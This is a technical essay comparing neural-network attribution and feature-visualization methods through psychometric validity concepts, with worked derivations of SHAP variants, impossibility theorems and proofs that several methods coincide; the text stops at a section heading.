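# Do interpretability methods measure different things? Testing attribution and feature-visualization methods for overlap and validity

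## Methods, constructs and the two naming errors

An attribution method scores each input feature of a trained neural network for its part in one of the network's outputs. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap. Feature visualization shows what a chosen unit inside the network responds to. Both belong to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, and both come in many versions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the number of attribution methods in the dozens. They draw on 56 papers that introduce methods and do not claim that their survey is complete.

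Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", and five different methods each produce a heatmap of that prediction. All five heatmaps are bright over a small metal marker that the hospital's technicians place in the corner of the image. If the methods work differently enough that they could have disagreed, their agreement is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the marker. If they perform the same arithmetic, the second to fifth heatmaps add no evidence. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since one of the heatmaps may be wrong or the methods may measure different things. Inspecting the heatmaps more closely does not resolve either ambiguity.

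Psychologists have faced this problem with questionnaires and mental tests for over a century, and they developed most of the tools for dealing with it.

### The methods

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

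Other methods remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. LIME switches parts of the input on and off at random and fits a small linear model to the outputs. The model's coefficients are the scores. Shapley-based scores, best known as SHAP, adapt a 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings. Features join one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins.

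Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network. At each neuron, it splits the amount among the neuron's inputs by a fixed rule that keeps the total constant. DeepLIFT similarly passes back the difference between the output and the output at a baseline. Grad-CAM, designed for image networks, takes the activation maps of a late layer, weights each by its average gradient and adds them into one coarse heatmap.

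Feature visualization has two main forms. In one, an optimizer adjusts a synthetic input to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In the other, a search through a dataset finds the real inputs that activate the unit most. The unit may be a single neuron or a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons. Many recent studies take their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the original network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

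A toy model shows that the names of attribution methods reveal little about whether their results will differ. Let the output be 3a + 0.5b, with a = 1, b = 8 and a baseline of zero for both, so the output is 7. The gradient is 3 for a and 0.5 for b, which makes a look more important. Gradient times input gives 3 for a and 4 for b, which makes b look more important. Integrated gradients, Shapley scores, occlusion and DeepLIFT also give 3 and 4, so the six methods produce only two different answers. The five methods that agree here can disagree on real networks, which are not linear.

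### Jingle and jangle

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they capture different things because their names differ. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the first to Edward Thorndike's 1904 textbook on mental and social measurement and the second to a 1927 book by Truman Kelley, whose example was the pair "intelligence" and "achievement".

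Reading research provides an example of the jingle fallacy. Two widely used tests, the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test and the Nelson Denny Reading Test, each contain a part called "reading comprehension". *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports that the two parts correlated at only .21 in one investigation and .15 in another, which means they shared about 4 and 2 percent of their variance. The readers ranged from average to very skilled, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, so the true overlap is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger for the tests to be interchangeable.

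*Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026) compares scales from workplace psychology as an example of a jangle. A scale for "work passion" includes the item "My work is a passion for me", and a scale for "love of one's job" includes "My work is more than a job to me, it is a passion". *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates the error with a similar pair from personality research, "grit" and "conscientiousness".

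Hartman also points out that psychologists pay more attention to jangles than to jingles, because redundancy shows up easily in correlations and factor analysis. Jingles, in which one label covers different contents, are harder to catch from scores alone. Some groups now search for both errors by computer, comparing the wording of scales with their labels, as in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*. With attribution methods, jingles should be easier to catch than jangles, since the formulas are public and anyone can compare them.

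Both errors occur there. The term "SHAP values" is a jingle for decision-tree models, because the values can come from either of two rules for filling in absent features, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two sets of scores differ whenever the features are correlated. They also show that integrated gradients is the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley charge from cost-sharing theory, which is a jangle across two disciplines.

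The field's broader vocabulary has the same problem. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list "interpretability" among the "suitcase words", terms that pack together several meanings, so that papers that seem to be in dialogue may be about different concepts. They also cite "deconvolution", which in mathematics means undoing a convolution but which deep learning researchers often use for the transpose convolution. *Mechanistic?* (2024) finds that the label "mechanistic interpretability" suggests a unity the field lacks, and that the hidden division leads to duplicated research. A jingle in the field's name can therefore lead to jangles among its methods, when two groups build the same thing under different names without reading each other's work.

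### Constructs and what they predict

A construct is what a measure is supposed to capture. In the X-ray case, the construct is the classifier's reliance on the marker, and the measure is the brightness of the heatmap. The target quantity lies between the two and is the exact mathematical quantity that the method computes or estimates. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates the question people bring to a method from what the method estimates. Feature attribution usually estimates local sensitivity, or a contribution relative to a baseline that the analyst picked. Claiming that a large value of that quantity means the classifier relies on the marker requires separate evidence.

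*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the standard account of such evidence. In its example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation needs no interpretation as a statement about sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to question, because X might equally measure academic ambition. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under electric shock, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition. No single correlation is decisive, but the overall pattern supports the anxiety reading because it matches what a theory of anxiety predicts, including where correlations should be absent.

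Cronbach and Meehl call the laws around a construct its nomological network, and hold that a construct is admissible only if some of those laws involve observable things. Reliance on the marker meets this requirement. If the classifier relies on the marker, erasing it should lower the pneumonia score, and pasting it onto a healthy X-ray should raise the score. Heatmaps for a second classifier, trained on images without markers, should not highlight the corner. A method whose scores don't track these results is a poor measure of reliance, though it may measure something else.

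The network also provides a check for naming errors. If two scales measure the same thing, they should correlate about equally with everything else. *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) develops procedures for comparing the two scales' patterns of correlations.

Sarpong and Commey hold that when two attribution methods differ, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. That is right if nobody has said what the heatmap is for. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about "aggressiveness". If one researcher means overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test is valid will persuade the first that it is not. But once researchers agree on a claim and its consequences, a method can get those consequences wrong, so the choice between methods is no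 longer a matter of preference.

Validity in this sense comes in degrees. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that 16 percent of the creativity test's reliable variance must be irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with laboratory problems that call for some creativity, 36 percent is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. That share then lies between 36 and 84 percent, and further studies can narrow the range. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the 1955 advice, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

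### Reliability and validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Most real comparisons fall between these extremes.

Among the five heatmaps, gradient times input and integrated gradients both use the same network's gradients, so agreement between them is closer to reliability than to validity. Agreement between integrated gradients and occlusion is stronger evidence of validity, because occlusion needs no gradients. But in the toy model those two also had to agree, so using different procedures does not guarantee independence.

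Convergent validity is evidence that independent methods aimed at one construct agree. Discriminant validity, which researchers forget more easily, is evidence that a method gives different results for different things. A heatmap that highlights the same edges for every class could agree closely with four others and still provide no information about the class. Criterion validity is evidence that results match an answer known by other means. Faithfulness, the word interpretability researchers use most, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and they score it in many ways.

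Measures can also agree because of how things are measured. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a union of a trait and a method, and variation in scores that comes from the method is method variance. In an early example, Edward Thorndike in 1920 thought a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voice quality was too high to be believed. The raters' general impression of each teacher had presumably influenced both. In Frontiers in Psychology's *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement* (2025), Arnulf and colleagues argue that language software can predict the statistics of questionnaires fairly accurately without any human answers. If so, part of the apparent structure in people's minds comes from the wording of the items.

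Separating the effect of a trait from the effect of the method used to measure it requires measuring several traits, each with several methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of all the correlations among these measurements, and Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading it.

### The case of social intelligence

Their classic example of a failed construct is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In 1936 Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, correlated its parts with those of a test of "mental alertness", a more ordinary kind of intelligence test. Campbell and Fiske took six of his ten subtests and arranged them by trait and by kind of task (memory, comprehension and vocabulary). The averages here are simple means of their figures.

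| What the two subtests have in common | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence, different tasks | .30, .23, .31 | .28 |
| Mental alertness, different tasks | .38, .58, .48 | .48 |
| Same task, different traits | .31, .48, .47 | .42 |
| Neither trait nor task | .31, .29, .35, .35, .30, .40 | .33 |

If social intelligence were a separate trait, two subtests of it should correlate clearly better than two subtests with nothing in common. They correlate slightly worse, at .28 (first row) against .33 (last row), though not for every pair. For example, memory for names and faces correlates .30 with the sense-of-humour subtest and .29 with the comprehension subtest of mental alertness. Someone who saw only the first row might have taken its three positive correlations as modest support for the social intelligence test. The subtests of mental alertness, which use the same three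 kinds of task, do correlate clearly better than subtests with nothing in common.

Campbell and Fiske then swapped the roles in the table, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as two methods of measuring them. The validities are now in the third row, which shows some validity for comprehension (.48) and vocabulary (.47) but not for memory (.31). The same fifteen correlations undermine one set of constructs and partly support another. Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the tester's purpose. The choice of baseline in attribution can also be treated either way. It is a nuisance for someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on in general, but part of the question for someone asking why one X-ray scored higher than another.

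### What carries over to neural networks

AI researchers have already applied some of this, mostly to benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from Campbell and Fiske's expectation that measures of one construct should correlate more with each other than with measures of something else. Closer to interpretability, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) tests the scores researchers use to grade explanations. It checks the correlation between repeated measurements, consistency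 across subsets of the data and agreement between raters.

In some respects networks are much better test subjects than people. A network with fixed weights doesn't remember an earlier test as a person would, so when two runs on the same input differ, the difference comes from the method or its settings or, rarely, from rounding in the hardware. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends running a method with several random seeds and reporting the findings that appear under every seed separately from those that depend on the seed.

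Researchers can also remove parts of a network and measure the effect. The same work scores how necessary a set of components is for a behaviour by replacing their activations with fixed reference values and measuring the share of performance lost. If the network gets 80 percent right when intact and 20 percent after the replacement, the necessity score is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. Researchers use such scores to test a circuit, a subset of components that they claim carries out a behaviour. The score depends on the reference values, which may push the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

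Interpretability methods can be tested on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. Human testing has no equivalent control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging demonstration in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. It collects cases where interpretability methods yield explanations of random networks. If a method produces an equally good explanation for a random network, that explanation is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

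The largest advantage is that researchers can build a network for which they know the right answer before any method runs. They can train a classifier on images where only the marker predicts the label, or set the weights by hand. Cronbach and Meehl turned to construct validation because psychologists often had no adequate criterion to check a test against. For the built network, researchers have such a criterion. But the network an auditor cares about was not built that way, so the result may not hold for it.

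Other parts of psychological testing transfer poorly to heatmaps. A correlation between two psychological tests is calculated across people, each a separate case. A correlation between heatmaps may be calculated across the pixels of one image, across images for one feature, or across networks, and these can give different answers. Two methods might agree closely on which pixels matter within each X-ray but disagree on which X-rays show the most reliance on the marker. Pixels also aren't separate cases in the way people are. An image 224 pixels on a side has 50,176 of them, but neighbouring pixels are so alike that the number of independent observations is much smaller, and a significance test that ignores this will overstate the evidence. There is also less theory to draw on. Cronbach and Meehl had a body of work about how anxious people behave, but "importance" has no agreed set of consequences,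 so researchers have to write them down before running the tests.

The easiest test for someone with five heatmaps is to write down the quantity each method targets, because two methods with the same target need no experiment to compare them. Proofs that methods coincide, in general or for certain kinds of network, shorten the list further. The remaining methods then need to be run repeatedly and checked for agreement with one another, and then checked to see that their scores change when the feature, the class or the network changes. The matrix combines these results. Feature visualizations go through the same steps in altered form, since their output is a picture and not a score per feature. Faithfulness scores are also measures and need testing before anyone uses them to rank methods. Networks with known answers take the most work to build, and they provide the closest thing to a criterion.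 Decisions about which methods to merge or drop, and about what an auditor should accept, depend on all of these results.

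## Stating what quantity each method computes

"Importance" has no formula, so a comparison of two attribution methods has to begin by stating what each one calculates. Sarpong and Commey trace most differences between methods to five choices, each of which specifies part of what "importance" means.

### The five choices

The value function defines the model's output when some features are absent. A network needs a number in every input slot, so nobody can simply leave a feature out. Let f be the model, x the input, and S the set of features that count as present. The interventional value function keeps the features in S at their actual values and fills the rest from a reference distribution, ignoring any correlation between the two groups:

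v(S) = average of f(x on S, X′ elsewhere), over reference inputs X′

The conditional value function averages the model's output over inputs from the data that match x on S:

v(S) = average of f(X), over inputs X with X = x on S

Either version can go into the Shapley formula. With d features in total and |S| of them in S, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over every S that excludes i

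The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S join before i when the order is random.

The reference is the baseline, and the path is the route from there to x. Integrated gradients needs both. With reference x′ and a straight path, its formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), integrated gradients with the reference (0, 0) gives each feature ½. Sarpong and Commey move the reference to (1, 0) and get attributions of (0, 1), because only x₂ now differs from the reference. A path from (0, 0) that raises x₁ first and then x₂ also gives (0, 1), because raising x₁ does not change f while x₂ is zero.

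The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as close to x. It matters most for methods such as LIME that fit a line to the model's outputs. The function 1 − e^(−5x) is almost flat at x = 1, with a slope of 0.034, but steep near zero. A line fitted over a wide range around 1 is therefore steeper than one fitted over a narrow range.

The conservation rule applies to methods that pass a quantity backwards through the network. Under the simplest rule in layer-wise relevance propagation, a neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. Other rules give more weight to positive contributions, so they split the same total differently.

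A specification sheet records these choices for one use of a method. The first two columns of the table below follow Sarpong and Commey's examples, a credit-risk model and an image classifier. The LIME column has the settings that *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses for small numerical datasets.

| | Interventional SHAP | Integrated gradients | LIME | Relevance propagation, simplest rule |
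|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | Absent features come from the reference records | Absent features take the reference's values | None | None |
| Reference | 1,000 training records | The same image, heavily blurred | None beyond the perturbed copies | Zero, implicitly |
| Path | None; averages over joining orders | Straight line, 200 steps | None | None |
| Perturbation distribution | None beyond the reference | None | Gaussian noise around x, variance 0.1, 100 draws | None |
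| Conservation rule | None | None | None | Split in proportion to each input's contribution |
| Scores add up to | f(x) minus the average output over the reference | f(x) minus f(reference) | No fixed total | f(x) |

The sheet should also state which output the method explains. In the credit example it is a probability of default, and in the image example it is a class score before conversion to a probability. Attribution scores for these two outputs are on different scales.

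### Two quantities under the name SHAP

Suppose a model is f = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁. This could happen if a spreadsheet contained the same measurement twice and the model read only the first column. Let the mean be 0 and the input (4, 4). The two value functions then give:

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 4 | 4 |
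| x₂ only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. If only x₂ is present, the interventional version fills in x₁ from the reference distribution, so the average output is 0. The conditional version uses only cases with x₂ = 4, where x₁ is also 4, so the output is 4.

Two features can join in two orders, and the Shapley value averages over both. The interventional scores are

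φ₁ = ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 4  
φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 0

and the conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 2  
φ₂ = ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 2

The interventional scores (4, 0) show which inputs this model uses and how far each moves the output from its average. The conditional scores (2, 2) measure how much each feature's value reveals about the output, given how the features vary together in the data. These conditional scores are for the extreme case of perfect correlation. If both features are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, the conditional scores are (4 − 2ρ, 2ρ). They are (3, 1) at a correlation of 0.5 and match the interventional scores only at zero.

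Replacing the model with f = x₂ or with the average of x₁ and x₂ exposes a weakness in each version. All three models make identical predictions on this data and have conditional scores of (2, 2), so those scores cannot show which column a model uses. The interventional scores are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), which do show this. But they depend on outputs at inputs such as (4, 0), which never occur in the data, and a trained network may behave unpredictably there. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers this reliance on unfamiliar inputs a serious issue for the interventional version. It criticizes the conditional version for requiring a further model of how the features are related.

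Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't use should ever get credit, as it can under conditional scores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) analyzes a case where a hidden cause drives two features and concludes that conditional scores can mislead. People looking for discrimination by proxy may still want these scores, since a lender's model can depend on a protected characteristic through other inputs even when the characteristic isn't an input itself.

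The name SHAP is used for both the conditional and the interventional version. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the conditional version but computed the interventional one in its experiments because it was easier. Specialists also classify methods inconsistently. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) class the work of Aas and colleagues as conditional and that of Sundararajan and Najmi as interventional. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) classes them the other way round. Chen and colleagues' classification fits better with *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), in which Sundararajan and Najmi criticize the conditional version at length and propose a single-baseline version instead.

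### Whether the methods formalize one concept

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats attribution methods as statistics. Just as a mean reduces a dataset to one number, an attribution method reduces a function, a data distribution and an input to a short list of numbers. It holds that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. For example, a model's error rate on new data has an interpretation because a low rate means the model will probably label the next case correctly.

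An intuitive concept has no formal definition, so nobody can prove that a formula captures it. Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close to proof. One is convergence, where separate attempts to formalize a concept turn out to be equivalent. Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions all define the same set of functions, which is strong evidence that this set matches the intuitive idea of computability. The other is derivation, where researchers list the properties that any acceptable formula must have and show that only one formula has them.

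Attribution methods all set out to show which features are important for a prediction, yet they give very different results, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that they cannot all formalize the same concept. Disagreement alone would not be enough for this conclusion, since noisy estimates of a single quantity also disagree. But the two-feature example has no noise, and the values of 0 and 2 for x₂ cannot both be correct if the importance of x₂ has one right answer.

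Shapley's theorem derives a single rule from a short list of axioms, but Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the axioms apply to v, and the theorem leaves the choice of v open. One axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes v. In the example, x₂ never changes the model's output, but it changes the conditional v from 0 to 4, so a score of 2 breaks no axiom.

Bordt and colleagues also claim that many attribution methods have no interpretation at all. This goes further than the argument from disagreement, which shows only that the methods don't share an interpretation. Each Shapley variant could still formalize its own concept. That concept is easy to identify in the two-feature case, but much harder for a heatmap over 50,000 pixels, where the scores depend on how the network responds to images unlike any in its training data.

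### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for an important group of methods, we cannot reliably tell from an attribution score alone how a small change to the input would affect the output. For example, we could not reliably tell from the score of the marker in the X-ray whether making the marker slightly brighter would raise the pneumonia output.

The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score equals the score the method would give for that feature's function alone. Interventional SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients when the model is smooth enough. Conditional SHAP is not linear. In the two-feature example,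 f = x₁ has no x₂ part, so linearity would require a score of 0 for x₂, but the conditional score is 2. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work. The plain gradient and LIME also fall outside the theorems.

There are two further conditions. The first is that the feature varies continuously and the baseline puts some probability on values outside the small interval around x that the question concerns. The second is that, whatever a model does inside the interval, the class of possible models includes every way of continuing it outside with two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them these methods recover the behaviour correctly.

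Now take any two behaviours inside the interval, such as rising and falling, and any rule that uses only the attribution scores to decide which one the model has. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest chance across all models with the second. The main theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

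Three models with a single feature show why. Let x be the marker's brightness, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and let the interval run from 0.9 to 1.1. The first model outputs 0 everywhere. Within the interval, the second outputs 10(x − 1), which rises steeply, and the third outputs 10(1 − x), which falls steeply. Below 0.9, the outputs of the second and third models follow a straight line to 0 at x = 0. All three models output 0 at both the baseline and the actual brightness, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 0 in all three.

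A feature can therefore have a positive score even when increasing it would not raise the output, so a rejected loan applicant cannot use the score to decide which way to change an entry. The model may also use a feature that scores zero, so a zero score for the marker does not rule out that the classifier uses it. Making the interval smaller does not solve these problems for SHAP or integrated gradients, because their scores still depend on how the model behaves at the distant baseline. The gradient does show whether the output responds to a small enough change.

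The main theorem is about the worst case, and a trained network may not resemble the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple curves and trained networks. For the curves axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time, for a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the effect of varying one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image result is less informative about heatmaps in practice, since it treats single pixels as features and people usually look at regions.

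These theorems are not about disagreement between methods, but later papers have described them loosely. Sarpong and Commey take them to show that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a kind of faithfulness, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. In fact, the proof constructs models on which all complete and linear methods agree. For any behaviour in the interval and any chosen score, some model has that behaviour and receives that score from every such method given the same baseline. If two of the five X-ray heatmaps come from interventional SHAP and integrated gradients, they could match exactly at the marker without showing what happens when the marker changes slightly.

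Two other impossibility results start from different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions if those functions involve a group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, because equally good models can rely on different features. For example, training could produce either f = x₁ or f = x₂, and a faithful ranking of the two features would reverse from one model to the other.

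### Whether declaring the definition is enough

One reply is that several definitions do no harm as long as everyone states which one they are using. The mean and the median are both "averages", and few people think one of them must be wrong. Bordt and colleagues remark that a benchmark to decide between the two would seem absurd. Chen and colleagues defend this view for Shapley values, recommending interventional scores for questions about the model and conditional scores for questions about the data.

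They tested the recommendation on two problems. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their average values in order of score. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly its interventional score. The test therefore adds little beyond the algebra, though it does confirm that the formula fits the question.

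The second problem was finding genes that affect drug response. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they assigned importance to genes the model had left out. This is better evidence because the simulation, not either formula, determined the right answer. Chen and colleagues also point out that an elastic net, a linear model that keeps correlated genes together, spreads importance across them without conditional scores.

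So the reply works when the declared quantity is precise and fits the question, but a short label such as "conditional SHAP" may not be precise enough. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a Lasso to data on 442 diabetes patients. It used three of the ten features, but the conditional scores also gave credit to the other seven. They then show that every feature gets exactly a tenth of the credit if no two patients share a value on any feature, which a little added noise would ensure. Fixing any one feature then leaves only the patient in question, so the first feature fixed gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders splits it equally. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist would require these details.

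Even a full statement of what a method computes does not establish that its scores support a claim. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Stating the value function and baseline would not have made that inference valid. Bordt and colleagues similarly note that scientists still misread p-values as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, even though p-values have an exact definition.

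Once the definitions are known, a difference between two methods' quantities can be informative about the model. Sarpong and Commey go too far in the other direction when they say that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the gradient is 0.034 and integrated gradients from zero gives 0.993, which shows that the output has levelled off. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model predicts death within five years without using body mass index, and the index gets an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score. The gap shows that the index carries information about the model's output through the features the model does use.

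When a claim is precise, testing it directly may be easier than finding an attribution score that implies it. Bilodeau and colleagues check whether a model responds to a feature by trying random values of the feature near x and seeing whether the output changes. This requires a known limit on the model's slope. If the slope is never more than 1, their formula implies that five evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90 percent probability, whether a 5 percent change in one feature can move the output by 1 percent. If the slope can be as high as 10, it takes 57. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten pixels of a watermark they estimate about 20,000 even with the lower slope limit.

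## Finding methods that are provably the same

Comparing two methods' formulas algebraically can sometimes prove that the methods always give the same scores. Such a proof takes less work than an experiment and covers inputs that no experiment would include.

Papers that unify attribution methods use "same" in three ways. Two methods have the same formula if their scores are equal for every input to every network of some stated kind, and only this sense makes one of them redundant before any testing. They belong to the same family if one general recipe produces both under different settings, though the two can still differ greatly. They give the same result in practice if their scores are close on the networks and data tested.

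### Relevance propagation as gradient times input

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that ε-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, is gradient times input with one change to the gradient, even though it doesn't look like a gradient method.

Neuron j takes the outputs xᵢ of the layer below, forms the weighted sum zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, and outputs xⱼ = f(zⱼ), where f is a nonlinear function. If neuron j has relevance rⱼ, neuron i in the layer below receives

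rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) × rⱼ

ε is a small number in the denominator that prevents division by zero, and the proof neglects it. The denominator also includes the bias bⱼ, so the bias absorbs a share of the relevance.

The relevance of the output neuron is its own output, f(z). One layer down, the rule gives

rᵢ = f(z) × wᵢxᵢ / z = xᵢ × [wᵢ × f(z)/z]

The ordinary derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ × f′(z). The expression in brackets, which we call the modified derivative D, replaces the slope f′(z) with the ratio f(z)/z.

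Now suppose that every neuron in some layer has relevance rⱼ = xⱼDⱼ. Since xⱼ = f(zⱼ), a neuron in the layer below has

rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) × xⱼDⱼ = xᵢ × Σⱼ Dⱼ × wⱼᵢ × f(zⱼ)/zⱼ

The last sum is the chain rule, again with f(z)/z in place of the slope. So each neuron's relevance in this layer is also its output times its modified derivative, and repeating the step extends the result to the input.

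For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and both 0 when z is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP therefore equals gradient times input. Two other groups had already proved this special case in 2016.

The equivalence is easy to check on a small network. Let y = 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the input (2, 3). The weighted sum is 4 and the output is 8. Under ε-LRP, x₁ receives 2/4 of the output, which is 4, x₂ receives 3/4, which is 6, and the bias receives −1/4, which is −2. The gradient is 2 for both inputs, so gradient times input also gives (4, 6).

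### Where the equality breaks

An implementation that leaves the bias out of the denominator splits the 8 in the ratio 2 to 3 and gives (3.2, 4.8). Whether a method called "relevance propagation" duplicates gradient times input therefore depends on whether its code includes the bias in the denominator.

The equality also fails for other nonlinearities. For tanh at z = 2, the ratio f(z)/z is 0.48 but the slope is only 0.07. The gap is larger for the sigmoid near zero, because the sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01, its ratio is about 50 and its slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features in networks with sigmoid or softplus nonlinearities, and they did not consider the results meaningful. Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for which the ratio at z = 1 is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08. These models also multiply activations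 together in their attention layers, which the proof does not cover.

DeepLIFT has a similar form. Ancona and colleagues showed that its standard version, the Rescale rule, multiplies the difference between the input and the baseline by another modified derivative. This one replaces the slope with

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the neuron's weighted sum at the baseline. If the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, then z̄ and f(z̄) are zero at every neuron and the expression reduces to f(z)/z. Under those conditions DeepLIFT and ε-LRP are the same method. ReLU and tanh satisfy f(0) = 0, but sigmoid and softplus do not.

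In a ReLU network without biases, then, four methods give the same scores: gradient times input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients matches the others because shrinking the whole input towards zero never switches a ReLU on or off in such a network, so the gradient is constant along the path. Four of the five X-ray heatmaps could be identical for this reason.

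Most trained networks do have biases. In the small network above, the bias of −1 makes z̄ = −1, so the DeepLIFT ratio is (4 − 0)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. DeepLIFT then gives (3.2, 4.8), while ε-LRP with the bias in the denominator still gives (4, 6).

### DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

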